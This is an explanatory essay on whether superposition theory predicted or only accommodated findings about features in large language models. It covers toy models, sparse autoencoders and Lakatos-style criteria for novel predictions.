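# Did superposition theory predict what was found inside large language models, or explain it afterward?

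## Superposition, toy models and sparse autoencoders

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network can keep track of more properties of its input than it has units, because several properties can share the same units in overlapping combinations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its insides, adopted the idea to explain why single units in image and language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned the hypothesis into a theory using very small networks trained on artificial data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) relied on it to take apart the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial language model.

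### Activations, features and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, called its activation. The activations of a layer with 512 neurons form a list of 512 numbers, which can be treated as a vector in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

Most work on superposition assumes that directions in activation space correspond to meanings. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender. Elhage and colleagues generalize from cases like this by giving each feature i its own direction Wᵢ. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents,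 such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a particular famous person. When features are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The linearity assumption covers only this step from feature strengths to activations, so detecting a floppy ear may still take a long and highly nonlinear computation.

The word "feature" is less precise than the formula makes it look. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular. It also refers to a larger network that usually does not exist, so nobody can simply look up a real model's features.

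A network would be fairly easy to read if every feature had its own neuron. Some neurons do respond to only one thing, and researchers call these monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make it very hard to trace a computation. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

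### The superposition hypothesis

The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores far more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions if it tolerates a little overlap between features. Once features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

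Overlap has a price, called interference. Suppose a later layer reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation vector with Wᵢ. The result is

xᵢ(Wᵢ·Wᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ).

The first term is the signal. Everything under the sum is false signal from other features whose directions are not quite at right angles to Wᵢ. These contributions add up when many features are active at once. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, the total is usually small, and a nonlinear step can filter it out.

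*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives a more intuitive version. If features can occur in any combination, the network has to distinguish exponentially many combinations, which uses up the available space. If only a few features ever occur together, most combinations never arise, and the network can use the space they leave to store other features. This is the mathematics of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long vector from a few measurements when most of its entries are zero.

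Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but finding them does not establish superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features start on separate neurons, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but only because the features no longer line up with the neurons. The directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and there are still as many dimensions as features.

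### The toy model

In a real network, nobody knows the true features in advance, so it is hard to tell whether they are in superposition. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using features they had designed.

Their data consist of vectors x with n entries, where each entry is a feature by construction. An entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, a weight for how much it matters to get that feature right. The set-up assumes that features are sparse, that there are more of them than neurons, and that some are more useful than others. The researchers argued for these assumptions from what was known about images and language, but did not measure whether they held in a language model. The toy model can therefore show what follows if the assumptions hold, but not whether they do.

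The network first compresses the n features into a smaller number of dimensions, m:

h = Wx.

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction Wᵢ that the network uses for feature i. From h alone, the network then has to reconstruct all n features:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature direction in turn. The bias b adds a constant to each result, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The bias turns out to be useful: a slightly negative value pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where ReLU deletes them. Training adjusts W and b to make the importance-weighted squared error as small as possible:

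L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

This loss does not directly reward superposition. The network can store m features cleanly and ignore the rest, and it did this when Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU, keeping the m most important features at right angles. With the ReLU in place, the outcome depended on sparsity. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data again stored two features cleanly and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

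The ReLU matters because, on inputs with a single active feature, it keeps much of the interference between features from adding to the loss. Without the ReLU, an overlap between features i and j adds Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)² to the loss, whether the overlap is positive or negative. With the ReLU, and with only feature i active at full strength, the overlap adds Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². This term is zero whenever the overlap is negative, and also when it is positive but small enough for the bias to cancel.

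### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with weights W = [1, −1]. The first feature pushes the single number h up and the second pushes it down, so h = x₁ − x₂. With the bias at zero, the reconstruction is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. For simplicity, each feature is either off (0) or on (1), and each is on 5% of the time, independently of the other.

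| Active features | Share of inputs | h | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only the first | 4.75% | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the second | 4.75% | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

Exactly one feature is on in 9.5% of inputs, and the network gets all of these right. It fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is zero, just as it is when neither is on. This happens in one of every 400 inputs on average and gives a squared error of 2 each time, so the average squared error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005.

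The alternative is to give the dimension to the first feature and always treat the second as absent. This produces an error of 1 whenever the second feature is on, or 0.05 on average, which is ten times the error from sharing. (A constant guess of 0.05 for the missing feature would lower this only to 0.0475.) Shi and colleagues calculate that, in general, the average error is 2p² for sharing and p for dropping a feature, where p is the probability that a feature is on. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as features become rarer.

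Shi and colleagues also show that the best linear readout from the same h can account for only half the variance of each feature, no matter how sparse the features are. A simple linear test can therefore give a weak result for a feature that the network stores and can recover with a nonlinear readout.

Elhage and colleagues trained many networks of this size, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature relative to the first. Depending on these settings, the second feature was not represented, took up the whole dimension, or shared it with the first, as in the table. The outcome changed abruptly as the settings varied, and a direct calculation of the losses gave roughly the same transition points.

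### Sparse autoencoders

The researcher knows x in the toy model, but in a language model has only the activations h and wants to infer the features from them. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each h is approximately a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Finding such a set from many examples of h is a standard mathematical problem called dictionary learning.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a two-layer network that solves this problem approximately. Its first layer, the encoder, expands h into a much longer list of numbers. Each unit i of the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which gives an activation fᵢ that is either zero or positive. The second layer, the decoder, holds one direction dᵢ for each unit and tries to rebuild the original vector:

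ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty the problem would have no unique solution, because with more directions than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum. The penalty favors sums that use few directions. It includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without using fewer directions, by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ correspondingly long.

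Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to more powerful dictionary learning algorithms partly because it can handle very large datasets; they trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like a layer of the model, so it should recover features about as well as the model does.

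Papers usually call the units of an SAE "features" too, which can be misleading. The researcher chooses how many units the SAE has, and the penalty forces their activations to be sparse. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and none of these figures is the number of features in the model. Researchers need further tests to establish whether a given unit matches something the model represents and uses.

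### The order of events

The idea of superposition and a method for undoing it were both in print six years before the toy model, though for word vectors and not for the inner layers of a network. In January 2016, Arora, Li and colleagues argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the different senses of a word lie in "linear superposition" in its embedding. The vector for "tie", for example, is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the act of tying, with more weight on the more frequent senses. They recovered the senses by sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, using about 2,000 shared directions.

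On 10 March 2020 Olah and colleagues applied the word "superposition" to neurons. They had found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car detector. They suggested that this superposition saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

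Cammarata has since changed his mind about InceptionV1. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that its neurons were confusing because of faults in the architecture and weak tools, rather than superposition. He calls this a working hypothesis. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them. If his explanation holds up, some of the best-known evidence for superposition was misread, though the arithmetic of the toy model would be unaffected.

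*Toy Models of Superposition* appeared on 14 September 2022. On 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had independently taken up the same method in response to the toy models. Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024.

### Prediction or accommodation

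Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" in their toy model, and more than a "post-hoc interpretation", because they had made the features. They also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In real networks, polysemantic neurons, which fire on unrelated concepts, were reported before the theory, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces these reports back to 2016. SAEs for language models came after the theory, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) credits the study of superposition with leading to them.

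How much of what researchers found inside large language models did they predict, by deriving it from the theory and stating it beforehand? How much did they accommodate, by fitting the theory to what they already knew or had learned first?

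## Choosing a standard: when does a success count as a prediction?

A finding can come after a theory without having been predicted by it. Everything Templeton and colleagues reported about Claude 3 Sonnet came after the toy model, but someone who had never heard of superposition might have expected some of it, and some of it may fit only because researchers had changed the theory in the meantime. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the nineteenth century and still disagree on whether a prediction deserves more credit than a good explanation of something already known. For a theory that keeps changing, the best place to start is the work of Imre Lakatos, who judged whole series of theories rather than single ones.

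### Hard core, belt and progress

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to repair Karl Popper's account of science. Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some observations, and that scientists should reject the theory if they make one of them. But good scientists often keep the theory. For 85 years astronomers accepted that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain, and they kept using the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought they were right to keep it. He explained why in a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, first published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*.

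A theory rarely yields a prediction by itself. To predict what will appear in the night sky, an astronomer needs the positions, masses and velocities of the planets as well as Newton's laws. If the prediction fails, he knows only that something in this combination is false, and he has to choose what to give up. Lakatos used the term "hard core" for the claims of a research program that scientists protect, and "protective belt" for the assumptions they are willing to change.

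Scientists do not change the belt at random. A program also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for developing it. In Lakatos's telling, Newton began with a single point-like planet going around a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law ruled this out, so he let both bodies revolve around their common center of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls, set the balls spinning and let the planets pull on one another. Difficulties inside the theory prompted most of these steps, and only toward the end did Newton start looking anxiously at the data. (Lakatos admitted that he tidied up his histories.)

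He used the word "model" for a stage like these, a set of conditions that researchers know they will have to replace and roughly how. The toy model of superposition is also a model in this sense. Nobody supposed that a language model's features are independent random numbers with a sparsity chosen by the experimenter, so pointing out that they are not is no refutation. The interesting question is what researchers found when they moved to something more realistic.

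Lakatos called a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that people did not expect before, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true. A program that meets both conditions is progressive, and otherwise it is degenerating. Anyone can check the first condition by working out what the new version implies, but checking the second may take a very long time, so he asked only that a prediction be confirmed every now and then. One of his favorite examples was Halley's comet. Halley observed part of its path, used Newton's theory to calculate the rest, and correctly predicted when and where it would return decades later.

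These tests exclude two kinds of success that seem respectable. One is empirical generalization. Someone who sees a white swan and concludes that all swans are white will probably be right about the next swan. Lakatos did not count this as progress, because he required a new fact to be improbable, or even impossible, given what people already knew. This is a strict standard for machine learning, where much sensible forecasting consists of expecting a method that worked on a small model to work on a larger one.

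The other is the ad hoc repair, of which he distinguished three kinds. The first predicts nothing new. The second makes new predictions, but none have been confirmed. The third may make predictions that are confirmed, but it is a patch unconnected to the program's plan. In one bad repair, Niels Bohr's followers changed a formula derived from his theory of the light that two-atom molecules emit. Measurements had contradicted the formula, so they replaced its term m² with m(m + 1). Their only reason was that the new formula fitted the data.

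### The superposition program

The papers on superposition do not sort their claims into core and belt, so a reader has to reconstruct the division. Lakatos did the same for William Prout, who never spelled out the research program that Lakatos named after him. Prout, a physician, proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers.

The hard core here seems to be the claims that networks represent features as directions in activation space and that they store more features than they have dimensions by letting those directions overlap. Without the first claim, the toy model's vectors Wᵢ would have no counterpart in a real network. If only the second were dropped, a dictionary would not need more directions than dimensions. Finding the right rotation would be enough to recover the features, though that might still be hard.

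Nearly everything else belongs to the belt, including assumptions about how sparse the features are, how much they differ in importance, whether they occur independently, how the network filters out interference, and whether a feature always takes up exactly one direction. The belt also includes the assumption that an SAE of a given size and penalty finds the directions that the model uses.

This lets researchers explain many failures without giving up the theory. If an SAE reconstructs the activations badly, they can blame the penalty. If its units are hard to interpret, they can suggest that the dictionary is too small. If they can't find a direction for some property, they can blame the dataset or suggest that the property isn't one of the model's features, an explanation that is always available outside a toy model. These explanations are all legitimate, and some may well be correct.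 Lakatos's test is whether the revised assumption then leads to a new prediction that comes true.

The positive heuristic is fairly clear. Researchers first work out what superposition looks like in a network whose features they know, then look for the same signs in ordinary trained networks and build tools to undo the superposition. This gives them plenty to do even when results fit the theory poorly.

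Lakatos also thought that research programs have to be judged against their competitors, and superposition has some. Cammarata denies the second core claim for InceptionV1, one of the networks where the idea began, and blames architecture and weak tools instead. On a more modest rival view, the first claim holds, but the feature directions are only rotated away from the neurons and don't overlap. A deflationary view of SAEs is that a method that only grouped similar inputs together would also produce units that people find easy to label.

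In a 2025 essay, *Mech Interp Is Not Pre-paradigmatic*, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey applied Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific change to his field. Kuhn, a historian of science, described long periods in which scientists solve puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, until unexplained results pile up and a crisis leads to a new one. Sharkey rejected the common description of his field as too young to have a paradigm, and divided its history into waves. The first studied neurons and the connections between them, and its anomaly was polysemantic neurons. The second, built around superposition and SAEs, has also collected anomalies. His candidate for the third is an approach he helped develop, which takes apart a network's parameters rather than its activations.

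This is a plausible history of what researchers worked on and why they grew dissatisfied, but it does not show how well the second wave did while it lasted. A paradigm can win followers by predicting things or by giving people a good way to talk, and Kuhn's scheme does not distinguish the two. It also gives anomalies a different role than Lakatos did. Lakatos thought neither an accumulation of anomalies nor a crisis was sufficient reason to drop a program. He required a rival that explains what the old program explained and predicts more.

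### What makes a fact new

Popper, and at first Lakatos, counted a fact as novel if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. Philosophers call this temporal novelty. One can usually check whether a fact meets this standard, but the standard gives the wrong result for the drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the drift, and scientists generally take this as strong evidence for the theory. Under the temporal standard, it wouldn't count in the theory's favor, because astronomers had already known about the drift for decades.

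Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed a different rule in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that he counted a fact as novel if it did not belong to the problem the theory's author was trying to solve. His main illustration was that Einstein had not used Mercury's behavior in building general relativity. Gardner pointed out in 1982 that this is a separate condition, since a fact can be part of the problem without being used in the solution. John Worrall developed this condition, which philosophers now call use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if people already knew about it. Lakatos adopted Zahar's amendment in a paper they wrote together on Copernicus.

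Alan Musgrave instead counted a consequence of a theory as novel if the best available rival did not share it. The drift in Mercury's orbit meets this standard too, because Newton's theory did not yield it in any straightforward way.

The three rules often disagree, but polysemantic neurons fail all of them. Researchers already knew about these neurons and wanted the theory to explain them, and rotated features would also produce them. Observations that already existed in 2022 but played no part in designing the toy model are harder to judge, because they fail the temporal rule but may still be use-novel.

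A theory can also change what people take the fact to be. Johann Balmer found a formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum well before Bohr derived it, so Bohr could be said to have explained an old fact. Lakatos thought this was half true, because Balmer's claim was about spectral lines, while Bohr's was about differences between an electron's energy levels, which was a new fact provided that Bohr's program proved itself in other ways. By the same reasoning, redescribing a polysemantic neuron as "several features in superposition" might one day count as a discovery. But it would count only if superposition theory had succeeded elsewhere, so it cannot be the success that establishes the theory.

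### Why fitting earns less

A small calculation shows what a theory loses by being adjustable. Suppose it contains one free parameter, k, which can take ten values, all equally likely at the start. An experiment has ten possible outcomes, and each value of k leads to a different one. A rival theory treats the outcome as pure chance, so it gives each outcome a probability of 0.1. The experiment comes out as number 7. The probability that the first theory gave to this result is

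P(E₁ | T) = Σₖ P(k) · P(E₁ | k) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

The theory fits perfectly with k set to 7, but it is no better than the rival, because for any other outcome, some value of k would have fitted just as well.

A second experiment also has ten possible outcomes and depends on the same k, which is already set to 7 and can't be adjusted. The theory now gives one outcome a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the other nine. The rival still gives each outcome 0.1.

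| Result | Probability under the theory | Probability under the rival | How far it shifts the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result, which fixes k | 0.1 | 0.1 | Not at all |
| Second result, as predicted | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 to 1 for the theory |
| Second result, any one of the others | 0.0011 | 0.1 | 90 to 1 against it |

Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should give the first a probability of about 91% after a successful prediction. The last row shows the risk that came with that gain, since a failed prediction would have counted far more heavily against the theory.

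Advocates gain nothing by dropping the parameter after the first experiment and presenting "k equals 7" as the theory. This version gave the first result a probability of 1, which seems to put it ten to one ahead. But before the experiment it was only a tenth as probable as the theory with k left open, so the two factors cancel. Advocates could also respond to a bad second result by adding another free parameter. The second result would then have a probability of 0.1 under the theory as well, and the two experiments together would favor neither side.

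This calculation doesn't depend on when the results were found. If both were known before anyone thought of the theory, it would still give the pair a probability of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, against 0.01 for the rival, a ratio of 9.9. One result is used to set the parameter, and the other counts as evidence. This is a good argument for use-novelty over the temporal rule, and it explains how Mercury's orbit could support Einstein's theory.

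A theory can get support from data it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Colin Howson's example of an urn with an unknown share of black tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, finds that 30% are black, and proposes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data suggested this hypothesis, and they also support it very well.

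The ten-value example leads to the same conclusion, since the first result raises "k equals 7" from a tenth to certainty among the versions of the theory but does not support the theory as a whole over its rival. Nobody doubts the background model of random draws in the urn example, whereas the background model for superposition is in dispute. An SAE fitted to a model's activations can provide a good deal of evidence about which directions to use if the theory is right, but much less about whether it is right.

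Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the danger of accommodation is overfitting. A curve with as many adjustable coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point, but it fits the noise along with the pattern and tends to miss the next point badly. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this. A theorist who accepts a slightly worse fit to keep the curve simple may accommodate the data without doing anything wrong.

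Machine learning researchers routinely guard against overfitting by testing on data kept out of training. This is much harder with a theory stated in words. Nobody can count the definitions of "feature" or the explanations of interference that a group of researchers would have accepted, the way one can count the coefficients of a curve. A forecast is more valuable when such free choices are hard to count, because it shows that the researchers had already made at least some of them.

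### Objections to the standard

Many philosophers think that whether a theory came before or after the data has no bearing on how strongly the data support it. John Stuart Mill wrote that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientific thinkers. John Maynard Keynes argued more carefully that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, or he would not have thought of it, and that these grounds, not the timing, make the hypothesis stronger. If it was only a lucky guess, proposing it first adds no support. *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction Over Accommodation* (Collins, 1994) and *On the Predilections for Predictions* (Harker, 2008) also argue against giving prediction much extra weight.

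Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) defends the opposite view with a thought experiment that inclines most people toward it. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the sequence and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both end up with the same theory about the coin and the same evidence, but the second seems obviously the one to bet on. Maher explains that her success is evidence of a reliable method. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall replies that the time order plays no scientifically significant role in Maher's account, which he regards as an imperfect statement of his own account.

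The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If everyone could see how a theory was developed, including every discarded version, we could ignore whether its forecasts came before the findings. Usually nobody can see this, so a dated forecast is useful evidence about the theory's development that the finished theory does not provide. This also helps explain why people regard a scientist who passes off an accommodation as a prediction as dishonest, and close to one who invents data (see *State of the field*). The natural explanation is that she is claiming more support than she has.

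Use-novelty seems to make the strength of evidence depend on what a theorist was thinking. Jarrett Leplin, among others, objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions have nothing to do with how well the evidence supports her theory. The objection is fair, but one can judge use-novelty from papers, which record the assumptions that went into a model and the findings it was meant to explain. Some borrowing will escape notice, so when the record is unclear it is safer to assume that researchers used what they knew.

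Paul Feyerabend raised a different objection to Lakatos's standard in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970). He argued that a program that looks degenerate today may be at the start of a long advance, so the standard has practical force only with a time limit. But any limit is arbitrary, because if scientists may wait, "why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, scientists could never use the standard to reject a program, which makes it a "verbal ornament".

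Lakatos answered that he was appraising programs, not telling anyone what to do. A scientist may stay with a degenerating program, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as he does not deny its poor public record. In Lakatos's words, "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". But he added that journals should generally refuse such a scientist's papers and that foundations should refuse him money, which weakens his reply because it tells journals and foundations what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in June 2026, still calls Feyerabend's challenge an open problem.

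The history supports Feyerabend, at least on forecasts. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that explaining group differences in IQ by environment was a degenerating program. Thirteen years later James Flynn documented large differences in scores between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental program regained its lead. Prout's idea took even longer to recover. The chemist Jean Stas declared it baseless in 1860, and Ernest Rutherford's school showed only after 1910 that a chemically pure element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights.

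So a poor score in 2026 would be weak evidence of where superposition will stand in 2040. But Feyerabend's argument doesn't count against recording what a research program had predicted by a given date and how those predictions turned out, because such a record doesn't require a rule about when to give up on the program.

### Four questions

For a particular success, the standard comes down to four questions.

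1. Did the claim follow from the theory?
2. Did someone state it before the evidence was in?
3. Would rival accounts have led people to expect something else?
4. Could it have failed?

For a success to count as a prediction, there must be an argument that leads from superposition to the claim. If the claim would be just as reasonable without any mention of superposition, the theory gets no credit for it, even if the person who made the claim believed the theory. The result must also have been unknown when the claim was made. A dated publication is the best evidence of this, and a result that the researchers had already seen in their own laboratory counts as known even if they hadn't published it. If the result was already known, it still matters whether anyone used it to build the theory.

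The answers to the last two questions determine how much a successful prediction supports a theory. If the rival in the ten-value example had given the second result a probability of 0.9, the theory's success would have shifted the odds in its favor by a factor of only 1.1. Almost no experiment could refute the claim that "this model has some features in superposition," since a researcher who finds none can say that she has not found them yet. Testing the units could refute a more specific claim, such as "at least half of these units will respond to a single recognizable thing."

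The answers to the first two questions sort most cases into four groups.

| Outcome | Did it follow from the theory? | Did someone state it first? | Example from older science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante prediction | Yes | Yes | The return of Halley's comet |
| Empirical extrapolation | No, from an observed pattern | Yes | The next white swan |
| Explanation of known facts | Yes | No | Mercury's orbit |
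| Later adjustment | Only after a change to the theory | No | Bohr's m² becoming m(m + 1) |

The groups do not form a strict ranking. Mercury's orbit was better evidence for Einstein's theory than many safe forecasts would have been, because he had not used it to build the theory and the rival theory could not explain it. Explaining facts that a theory was designed to explain is much weaker evidence. Extrapolation gives no support to the theory, though it can be extremely useful to people deciding what to build and may be more reliable than anything derived from a theory.

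Failed ex ante predictions belong on the record with the successful ones, because leaving them out would make almost any research program look progressive. An adjustment made to explain a failure can still earn credit later. Wolfgang Pauli proposed his exclusion principle to explain why some spectral lines predicted by Arnold Sommerfeld's refinement of Bohr's theory never appeared. The principle later reshaped the theory of the periodic table and predicted facts that were unknown when he proposed it.

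## The claims on record before May 2024

Most forecasts about superposition in real networks go back to the 2022 toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues. It contains results on small networks, explanations of old findings, expectations about large models, guesses, and a long list of questions. Only some of this can count as prediction, and sorting it requires checking when they wrote each part, because they kept editing the paper after they published it.

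### Two versions of the 2022 paper

The web page still carries its original date of 14 September 2022, although Elhage and colleagues have since revised it. The preprint server arXiv has a copy of the first version, so readers can identify later additions.

In the first version they described finding feature directions in a trained network as a "sparse coding" problem. On the current page, the words "or dictionary learning" follow in parentheses. The terms are synonyms, but anyone who used the current page to check whether the authors named dictionary learning in September 2022 would get the wrong answer. The current page also has a section on sparse coding that the first version lacked. It cites a follow-up by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had recovered features from toy data with a sparse autoencoder, and it calls the situation "quite optimistic". In the first version,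 the authors' verdict was that every approach to resolving superposition begins to look "very difficult" for modern language models. (The current page keeps that sentence too.)

They originally traced the hypothesis to polysemantic neurons, but now give Arora's work on word vectors as the earliest source they know of. They also later added the sentence contrasting the "ground truth" of a toy model with a "post-hoc interpretation".

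Both versions refer to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?", on features that take up more than one direction. The appendices at the end of the first version cover only nonlinear compression and a theorem from compressed sensing. The authors had evidently thought about multidimensional features by September 2022, but referring to an appendix about them doesn't count as predicting that they would be found.

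The safest rule is to use the first version for anything dated 2022, and to date each later addition by the first independent document that mentions it. Many of the comments at the bottom of the web page have no date. *Circuits Updates* (May 2023), a set of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, mentions several of the studies described in the comments, so those studies existed by then.

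### Four facts the authors already knew

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the "best validation" of their toy models' usefulness was that the models agreed with what researchers had already observed about polysemantic neurons. They listed four such observations.

The comparison needed a different toy network from the one described earlier. In the earlier network, one can rotate the hidden activations and adjust the weights to match without changing any output, so it is meaningless to ask whether a particular hidden neuron represents a single feature. The researchers therefore put a ReLU on the hidden layer and trained the network to output the absolute value of every feature. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without superposition, but the data had 100. When all the features were always active, each neuron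 represented a single feature. When each feature was active on 10% of inputs, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.

The first observation on the list, that polysemantic neurons exist, does not support the hypothesis under use-novelty, because these neurons led to the hypothesis. The toy network was also certain to have them once it was in superposition.

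The second is that clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer. The toy network reproduces this at intermediate sparsity, where the most important features tend to get the clean neurons. But the paper was partly meant to explain this mixture, since it opens with the question of why neurons sometimes align with features and sometimes don't. Some sparsity setting would also have matched almost any real layer, because the network can produce only clean neurons, a mixture, or only polysemantic ones. The mixture is weak evidence against the rival view that features are merely rotated away from the neurons, because a random rotation would leave hardly any clean neurons.

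The third observation is better evidence. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth. Elhage and colleagues wrote that a "major prediction" of their model is that polysemanticity rises as features become sparser, and they suggested that features become sparser in later layers. A floppy ear, for example, is less common in photographs than a simple edge. Their toy network has a single hidden layer, so they can't have built a trend across layers into it, and the evidence may well be use-novel. It is weakened by the assumption that later features are sparser, because nobody had measured how sparse the features in each layer were. Elhage and colleagues listed ways of estimating this among their open questions.

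The fourth claim concerns transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. The authors reported that, in their experience, neurons in the first MLP are often extremely polysemantic. They suggested that if this MLP determines which meaning of a word applies, such as whether "die" is English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans, then its features are very rare, and the toy model implies a lot of polysemanticity.

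Polysemanticity is worst late in the image network and extreme at the very start of the language network. The theory's explanation in both cases is that the rare features are there. Both explanations could be right, since images and text are very different. But without a separate measurement of sparsity, researchers are inferring it from the polysemanticity it is supposed to explain, so a layer's sparsity works much like the free parameter k in the ten-value example.

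One match outside the list is more specific than any of the four. Many neurons in the absolute-value network have a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron seems to respond to a single feature if one examines only the inputs that activate it most, but it is polysemantic at lower activations. Anthropic researchers had reported this pattern in language models in an earlier 2022 paper on the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function meant to discourage polysemantic neurons. The toy task did not require the pattern, but the researchers already knew about it and described the resemblance as "only suggestive". Superposition was already their favored explanation in the earlier paper, where they took their results as "moderate evidence" for it over the alternatives, according to the summary in *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*.

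### Expectations about real networks

Most of the forward-looking claims are in a discussion of how to get rid of superposition. Elhage and colleagues saw three options: train a network without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or change the network a little so that the directions are easier to find.

For the second option, they described the data for a large language model as a table of activations for millions of neurons on billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers would have to factor this table into perhaps a thousand or more times as many directions as there are neurons, without knowing how many features to look for. They thought this was the right mathematical problem if the hypothesis was true. They did not forecast when anyone would solve it, what share of the directions people could interpret, or whether the model would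 turn out to use them. The general idea wasn't new, as Arora's work on word senses shows.

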